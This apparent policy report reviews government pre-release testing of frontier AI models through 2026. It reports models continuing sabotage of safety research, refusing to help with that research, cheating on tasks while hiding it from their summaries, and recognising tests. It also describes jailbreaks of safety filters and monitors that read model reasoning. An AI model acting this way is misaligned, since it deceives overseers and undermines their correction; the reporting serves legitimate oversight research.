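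Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when its reasoning was bad, but their access didn't include the training details needed to test this. They recommend that somebody with those details do so. For now, only Anthropic can test this hypothesis, which is the most important in the report. In its August statement, the company had already named motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of narrow tasks as the alignment problems to work on. It is not clear whether UK AISI's findings influenced later changes to Claude.

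UK AISI's other alignment experiments with Claude gave milder results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues tested four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed cases of a model sabotaging safety research. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with it. By April 2026, such refusals were almost absent in two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

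The April tests also placed each model in the middle of a task in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. UK AISI urged caution about these figures because the models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Still, like the Mythos 5 result, the figures suggest that a model may be more willing to continue something harmful than to start it.

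### The nuclear classifier

The classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is more an engineering project than an experiment, but a test of it did produce a result. A student asking how reactors work may use many of the same words as someone trying to design a weapon, and a company that blocked every nuclear question would annoy many students and engineers.

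The NNSA supplied a list of signs of a risky conversation, which Anthropic used to build the classifier. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts that it wrote itself. NNSA experts then checked the results, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier was 96% accurate in this preliminary testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company and the agency had by then worked together for over a year.

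A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were missed dangers and how many were false alarms. The difference matters because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is harmless. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were a real concern, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real case. A test with 300 prompts is too small to rule out such a rate. If half the prompts were harmless and the classifier got every one right, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

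Anthropic was already using the classifier on Claude's traffic when it announced the results. In the announcement, it wrote that early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations, but it gave no comparable accuracy figure for them. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

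The valuable access here was Anthropic's access to the NNSA's knowledge, since the NNSA didn't need an unreleased model to write a list of warning signs. Anthropic could train a classifier without help, but much of what makes a nuclear question worrying is secret, and a developer that guessed at it could easily have watched for the wrong things. Of the studies here, this one's government contribution would have been the hardest to replace. The work also reached a product, which can be shown for few published evaluations.

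### Biology at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, another part of the American nuclear-weapons complex, announced a biology evaluation in July 2024. Most earlier tests of biological risk used written questions. This one would test whether GPT-4o could help people do practical laboratory work, where a beginner may know the theory and still fail because of poor technique. Scientists chose harmless standard tasks, such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, to stand in for more dangerous ones. Trained scientists and novices would do the tasks with the model's help, given through images and speech as well as text.

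The design addresses a weakness of written tests. It also needed both partners, since Los Alamos has the laboratories and the biologists, and OpenAI's real-time voice system was not yet public. But the announcement contained a plan and no results, so it isn't evidence of what GPT-4o adds to a person's skill.

### Persuasion

The persuasion studies needed the least from developers. In experiments that UK AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss 707 political issues with chatbots and measured how much their opinions changed. They tested whether a model's size, training, instructions, or information about the person affected how persuasive it was.

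Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person made much less difference. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results suggest that a political campaign wouldn't need the largest model to persuade people, and that it might mislead them unintentionally.

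A later study by UK AISI and Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey, because survey participants can call an argument convincing without giving anything up.

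Neither study depended on a testing agreement. Researchers can train open models to persuade and pay to use closed ones like any other customer. UK AISI provided staff and the means to recruit tens of thousands of participants, which few university departments have. That is a good reason for a government to employ researchers, but it isn't evidence of what partnerships with developers produce. Developers might be less willing to fund research that shows their products changing people's votes, so public money may matter more here than access.

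### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The newer research partnerships have less published work credited to them. By 26 October 2026, UK AISI had not listed any experiment on its blog as a product of its ten-month-old memorandum with Google DeepMind or its May agreement with Microsoft, though the list could include a joint study that isn't labelled as one.

Isaac and Larter mention one collaboration from before the memorandum, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which also involved OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues for preserving developers' ability to read a model's reasoning and reports no new experiment. The Mythos 5 investigation has since complicated that argument, because readable reasoning is less useful when the model's justifications are wrong.

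### Which results bear on alignment and which on misuse

The Mythos 5 investigation and the sabotage tests are about alignment. UK AISI had switched off filters meant to stop misuse, but nobody asked Mythos 5 to attack an outsider, and the investigation was about why it did. The nuclear classifier and the Los Alamos plan are about misuse, where the danger is that a model helps a person with bad intentions. The persuasion studies are mostly about misuse too, although a model pursuing its own aims could also use persuasion.

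Poisoning is harder to classify. It is a security and misuse problem because the attacker is a person, but it produces a model that does something its developer never intended and that ordinary alignment tests would probably miss. Of the completed work, only the alignment experiments relied on access that developers could have refused. The scarce input for the nuclear classifier was the government's own knowledge, and the poisoning and persuasion studies could have gone ahead without any agreement.

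## What governments saw before models were released

Developers decide whether a government can test an unreleased model, and few allowed it at first. In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute their models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to such access, which fits the company's own account of British testing since November 2023. Some companies also objected to separate tests in every country.

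The British and American institutes ran their first joint tests late that year, examining Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases. They published these results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December, about two weeks after that model's release.

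### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 a leading developer could still release a model without explaining who had tested it. Google let anyone use an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March, but published nothing about its safety testing. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the release had no model card (another name for a system card) because it was experimental, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that accused Google of breaking its promises.

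At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The spokesperson was describing Google's own tests and did not say in that statement whether any government had received the model.

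Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the model card Google eventually published meagre. Google promised a fuller report only "once per model family", which could leave out specialised versions that behave differently. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model". The complaint was about publication more than access, but without a card outsiders couldn't tell whether any access had been given.

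Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have made testing by UK AISI a normal part of their releases, apart from an interruption in 2026. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute that September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described it as the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. OpenAI's system cards now include whole sections on UK AISI's findings, so some results are published on the day of release.

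Google has become more open about its own tests than about those run by outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 named UK AISI among the bodies that had early access. But its safety documents didn't name the outside testers, so readers can't match a finding to an institute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, complained about this omission. Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of the decision to the company.

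### What access can include

The simplest measure of access is how many days before release it began, but governments and developers rarely publish this. Private testers' dates give some idea of what is normal. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, 47 days before release. The June executive order's "up to 30 days" falls between the two.

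Some models don't have a single release date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, went only to selected partners. A government that tested such a model after those partners had it, but before any later public version, could still describe its access as early.

Testers who get more time with a model usually get a less finished version. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested without outer filters rarely refused requests to help get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Testers need the final version to check repairs like this one, because tests of only the early version would have described a weakness that OpenAI then fixed. They also need an early version, because with only the final one SecureBio might have missed the weakness or found it too late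 for OpenAI to repair.

Testers also need access to a model both with and without its safeguards, so they can measure the safeguards and the model's underlying skills. For UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute disabled the cyber safeguards and had the models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. UK AISI warned that this result doesn't show what the public version would do.

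A model's written reasoning can reveal that it considered cheating, even when its final answer looks innocent. Some testers see the full reasoning and others only a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that UK AISI saw the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that of the older models it used for comparison, so a difference in results between them could come from what the testers could read. UK AISI also saw the reasoning of the safety monitor, a separate model that decides whether to block an answer. Seeing it helps testers work out why an attack failed and improve the next one, an advantage real attackers don't have.

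Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting a model. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits OpenAI and Anthropic with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. There is less evidence that governments learn how a company trains a model or what has gone wrong inside the company. METR had a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher when it assessed Mythos 5.2, but nobody has described a government institute getting the same. UK AISI investigated Mythos 5 without details of the model's training.

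Finally, testers need time to report before launch. With GPT-5.5 in April 2026, they ran out of time, or at least of usable access. OpenAI changed its safeguards after a problem came up, and its own outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But UK AISI could not run the tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

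Institutes' own reports still appear after release. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. On 29 September, 26 days after OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's model card, the press reported UK AISI's finding that the model attempted supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The delays in 2024 were about the same. OpenAI may well have had the results privately much sooner, but customers deciding whether to use the model did not.

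### Nine releases compared

The table covers nine releases by four developers. "Not established" means that the sources don't show whether a government had access. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tests for malicious use and loss of control, but no government test of Grok 4 is publicly known. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google released the model on 18 November 2026. No government test of Gemini 4 Neon is publicly known either.

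| Release | What UK AISI received | What UK AISI reported | What CAISI received and reported | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (OpenAI, summer 2025) | Versions without refusals; the safety monitor's reasoning | Over a dozen weaknesses in biological safeguards | Access to ChatGPT Agent; two security flaws | OpenAI's 2025 account |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established | xAI |
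| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, November 2025) | Pre-release version | No confirmed sabotage of safety research; frequent refusals to help with it | Not established | Souly and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Pre-release access, but no working test of the final safeguards | Cyber results | Cyber results; type of access not established | OpenAI; Transformer |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | Access; timing not established | Several weaknesses | Apparently tested; no findings in the card | Transformer |
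| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, July 2026) | Pre-release access; full reasoning; safeguard details | Cyber, alignment, monitoring and safeguard results | Access not established; no findings in the card | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | Pre-release version | Frequent suspicion of being in a test | Not established | UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | Version without cyber safeguards; timing not established | Success on the hardest cyber range | Not established | UK AISI |
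| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind, November 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Artificial Analysis, for the release only |

UK AISI's findings are public for seven of the nine models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The nine aren't a fair sample of all releases, since models with detailed cards are easier to include, but the gap in public findings between those two companies and the others is large. It is more surprising for Google DeepMind, which was the first to give UK AISI access and later promised "priority technical access". Google may be giving the institute everything it asks for without saying so publicly.

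The sources don't give the date when a government got access to any of the nine, so an outsider can check that UK AISI had GPT-5.6 before release but not whether it had the model for three days or six weeks. The length of access matters more as releases speed up. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, so an institute that wanted a month with each would have been testing two or three at once.

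### What companies repaired in 2025

The clearest effects of government testing are repairs to safeguards. In autumn 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes. The lawyer Tom Whittaker summarises both accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

UK AISI and CAISI attacked several successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen users' prompts to Claude and its responses. The testers got past them with hidden instructions, disguised text and automatically refined attacks, and also found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic responded by improving particular filters and, for some findings, changing the overall structure of the system. The structural changes are more useful because they can block attacks that nobody has tried yet.

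CAISI's work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, was closer to ordinary computer security. The testers found two new flaws that could, under some conditions, let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user. The testers combined conventional software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A security team that looked only for software bugs, or only for ways to mislead the model, could have missed this combination. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

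UK AISI focused on biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers had versions that would answer anything, so they could check separately whether an attack got past the filters and whether the answer was useful to someone planning harm. They reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

These accounts come from the companies and the institutes, which all have reason to describe the collaboration as a success. They are more believable because the repairs are specific and because a company admitted something unflattering, that officials took over its product half the time. Whittaker's summary doesn't show whether each flaw was found before or after the product launched, so some repairs may have come after customers were already using the flawed version.

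Test results have also changed governments' assessments. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Constantin reported that after GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. This advice came a fortnight after the model's release and would have helped defenders more before it.

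### GPT-5.6 from preview to launch

The system card for GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models, gives the fullest public picture of what a government saw of one release. OpenAI began with a limited preview, apparently by 27 June 2026, when it updated some charts in the card, and made the general release on 9 July. UK AISI had Sol, the largest model, early enough for what OpenAI calls independent pre-deployment evaluation, but OpenAI does not give the date. Four private organisations started testing on 3 June, 36 days before general release. The card contains no UK AISI results for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI rated all three models "High" for both cyber and biological risk.

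In the cyber tests, Sol scored 95% on UK AISI's expert-level puzzles and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, a difference within the margin of error. The institute also tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of improvement. Neither model completed an attack on a second, better-defended network. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside, and noted that real networks are larger and more complicated.

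The alignment tests were mostly reassuring. UK AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research on its own initiative, and Sol never refused to help with such research. In about 1% of cases in the continuation test, which the institute had also given to Claude models, Sol actively continued sabotage that was already under way, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but left it out of what it told the user. The 76% figure is based on a small number of cases, but it supports the argument for giving testers the full reasoning.

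Sol also tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the cyber tests. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI's card is dated 9 July, so this apparently happened more than two weeks before the more serious incident in UK AISI's test systems. In hindsight, it was a small warning about the risks of giving agents open internet access.

UK AISI then studied how well a monitor could catch such behaviour. It gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, which created an incentive to cheat. In some cases Sol seemed to anticipate the checks and took more sophisticated steps to avoid them than GPT-5.5 did. In its reasoning, it often called its methods cheating, but it then played them down or left them out of its summaries. Monitors that read only Sol's actions did much worse than monitors that read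 its reasoning, especially the raw text. UK AISI found that Sol had some control over what it wrote in its reasoning, but not enough to hide a plan reliably.

These findings mean that a company that sees only Sol's final messages could get a misleading account of how it did the work. OpenAI and UK AISI could read the original record of the work.

The safeguard tests went worst for OpenAI. UK AISI's testers had the exact wording of the company's policies, the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the filters had flagged. OpenAI repaired its system between rounds, but the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable.

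It is uncertain how much safer this made GPT-5.6. At launch, OpenAI said it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. It was less guarded about its private testers, saying it had dealt with all their findings. UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar attacks. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks at first and on none after repairs, but the 0% likewise applies only to that attack. In a separate set of deliberately difficult examples, the company's monitoring caught 80.6% of the cyber cases and 94.8% of the biological ones.

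The testing led to repairs before launch and made an attack harder by some unknown amount, but it left a weakness that both sides knew about. The institute's special access made its job easier than a criminal's would be, so "within hours" may understate the time an outsider would need. The card reports no change to the model itself in response to UK AISI's alignment results. OpenAI treated Sol's tendency to go beyond what users intended, which it had also seen in its own tests, as a research problem for future models. This is probably typical, because a company can adjust a filter in days, whereas changing a model's tendencies may require more training and another round of tests.

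### Why the cards credit Britain and not America

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. OpenAI's card confirms this, describing UK AISI's work on cyber capabilities, alignment, monitoring and safeguards but giving no CAISI results in any of these areas. Transformer is the only source here for the claim about Anthropic's card.

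CAISI is absent from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, but it did test earlier releases. The card for GPT-5.5, less than three months older, has separate sections for cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI alone found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its absence from the GPT-5.6 card therefore wasn't due to a lack of skill or a settled habit at OpenAI of leaving it out.

CAISI may simply have fewer people to do the work. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. Breaking safeguards takes a lot of labour because each fix needs another round of attacks. A small team might reasonably measure what a model can do and leave the jailbreaks to UK AISI.

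Another possibility is that CAISI found things and told only the government and the developer. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. It also seems to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before export controls took the model offline in June, though it isn't clear whether the testing came before or after release. Some of its results may be classified, and that summer it faced limits on what it could publish. The cards are therefore a poor guide to how much American testing took place, though they do show that the public can check far less of it.

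### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good result in such tests is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave with real users, because it may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, Joe O’Brien warns that a model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Apollo Research (2026), a private testing organisation, expects this to become harder to spot as models get better at concealing it.

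Testers still learn something if a model sabotages a task despite suspecting a test. A model also can't fake breaking into Zero Energy 12 times. So for now, governments learn more from early access about what a model can do than about what it will choose to do.

More realistic tests would help. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings where people use a model. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6 by replaying real conversations and coding sessions and having the new model, Sol, continue them. Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded in these replays, though such reasoning was much more common in some ordinary alignment tests. A government institute can't easily copy this method, because it requires records of what customers and staff typed, and none of the published memoranda explicitly provides for sharing those.

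## When access or publication was cut off

A testing partnership needs a developer that will share its models and governments that will allow the work to continue. In 2026 the US government told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models, forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. As far as is publicly known, none of these decisions formally ended a testing agreement.

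| Episode | Began | Ended | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's publications | May and June 2026 | Only in part by 5 December | Public reports on American models | Testing, guidance, cyber reports on Chinese models |
| Export controls on Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 30 June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at first | Talks between Anthropic and officials |
| British access to new American models | Late September 2026 | 11 October, according to the press | Sharing before an American review | Publication of finished British tests |

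### CAISI's missing reports

NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Later that month, without giving a reason, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described them, as Transformer reported in July. In early December, NIST's list of AI news still had no entry for the agreements, although it had one for CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published four days before the agreements were announced. CAISI apparently went on testing, so the agreements probably survived. But the May announcement was one of two press releases from which outsiders mainly knew the American terms.

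On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. The officials, who included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

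The instruction interrupted little public reporting on named American models, because CAISI had published no known report on one for 18 months. The last, on OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024. The bigger loss may have been CAISI's results in developers' system cards, which OpenAI included for GPT-5.5 in April but not for GPT-5.6 in July. The instruction probably didn't break any promise to publish, either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

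Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should have a role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still leave the decision to them.

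On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the missing web page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A year earlier, the administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this subject and to publish "as appropriate", so officials could stop publication without contradicting the plan.

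By 5 December, CAISI had resumed only some of its publishing. It had assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and published a joint report with UK AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It had also issued guidance in October and a draft on measuring uplift. NIST's list shows no new assessment of an American model. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad, but it was right about the models that CAISI's agreements cover.

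The original reason for the pause should also have expired. Agencies had until 1 August to design the order's testing framework, and an official said on 3 August that it was finished. Four months later, the reports on American models were still missing. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an example of what CAISI can still publish. It appeared on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and before the model's weights were due to go online. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is a model running its own code on the target. Kimi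 K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it in an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

UK AISI and CAISI gave the American results mostly as averages across unnamed models. The anonymity didn't hide much, because the best unnamed model completed the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, the same score OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks earlier. But the averages prevent readers from seeing whether one company's models are more dangerous than another's, or whether a model is better at attacking than its previous version.

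### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone.

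In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators described what happened next. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a defined group of trusted partners, and that day OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. It had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be what the senators called a "narrow jailbreak finding". According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company had apparently told the department about a way to bypass the models' limits on finding software flaws.

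CAISI was well placed to judge how serious this was, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and its staff seem to have tested the model only days before the shutdown. Officials reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on the model's capabilities, and the following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. Transformer nevertheless concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened, and attributed the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access.

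Transformer's evidence is indirect, since officials could have given weight to CAISI's results without telling any journalist. If its account is right, the partnership worked as intended, with a developer sharing a model and government staff testing it, but the people who made the decision apparently relied on something else. A testing agreement couldn't have prevented that, because an agreement with a developer doesn't oblige other officials to consider CAISI's results.

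The government also does not seem to have applied a consistent standard to the two companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests. The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models over what the senators understood to be one narrow finding, though the undisclosed concern may have been worse than the public description. The senators asked the administration how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and what chance a company would get to present technical evidence. CAISI's test results would be relevant to both questions.

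The shutdown probably affected safety researchers as well as customers. The directive covered all foreign nationals, and the U.S. Senate letter doesn't mention an exemption for allied governments, so UK AISI presumably lost access to both models. By late July it was running Mythos 5, either again or for the first time. Losing a model for 18 days is an annoyance for academics in the middle of an experiment, but it could be most of the useful time for a government trying to test a model around its launch.

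### Seventeen days without new models for Britain

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review before giving new models to UK AISI. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testing before releasing it that month. As far as the public record shows, the White House made no threats. But after the events of June, both companies knew how quickly the government could take a model off the market, which would have made the request hard to refuse.

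The request stood for 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. That is consistent with a reversal but doesn't prove it, because the institute may have received the model before the request. METR had it by 23 September, and nobody has published the date on which UK AISI received it.

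A 17-day delay uses up much of the time that testers normally get. SecureBio, for example, received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release, so a delay that long would have left it five days, too few for several rounds of attacks and repairs. UK AISI probably lost less testing time than this, because its own pause in its riskiest cyber tests lasted until 1 October and covered part of the same period.

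UK AISI kept working with the access it had. On 29 September the press reported its findings on supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra. In October it published a study that included 300 runs of Mythos 5.1, which it had not tested before release. Britain had lost the chance to find problems in Mythos 5.1 before customers had it, but could still study the model afterwards. Studying a model after release is often good enough for alignment research, because an explanation of why a model misbehaves stays useful after launch. It is much worse for safeguards work, because customers and attackers get the model before anyone has fixed its weaknesses.

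Britain couldn't have solved this by negotiating better memoranda with the companies, because the US government isn't a party to them. A firmer promise of access would only have forced a company to choose which government to refuse. Britain has had an agreement with the United States on joint tests and shared access to models since April 2024, but it did not stop the White House from making its request.

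### How Executive Order 14409 works

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, number 14409, is the closest thing the United States has to a standing procedure for government access. The White House gave agencies 60 days to set it up. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
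2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
4. The developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it, and the two sides choose those partners together.

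The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing this system, and the NSA director isn't required to consult it about a particular model. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, so the government could have more time before the public launch if the developer waits to sell the model widely.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't tell whether its model is covered without approaching the government, which the order doesn't require it to do. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer can't go to court if officials take longer than 30 days or refuse to explain a designation.

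The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the system could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order also provides no new money, and CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center. The Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testers had finished or while they still disagreed with the developer. Formally, the developer could release the model, but doing so would be risky after what happened to Fable 5.

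The order therefore doesn't fix the problem that the export controls exposed. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order, when the classified testing process could hardly have existed yet. Even if the process had been finished, the department could have acted without waiting for a test, because the order doesn't require agencies to do so before they use their other powers.

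In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out another weakness, which is that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision on who meets it, and no outside technical expert can catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but doesn't run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on developers' money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

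Her proposal would let someone check a secret test without making it public. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. A developer that suspected political motives behind a designation might not be reassured.

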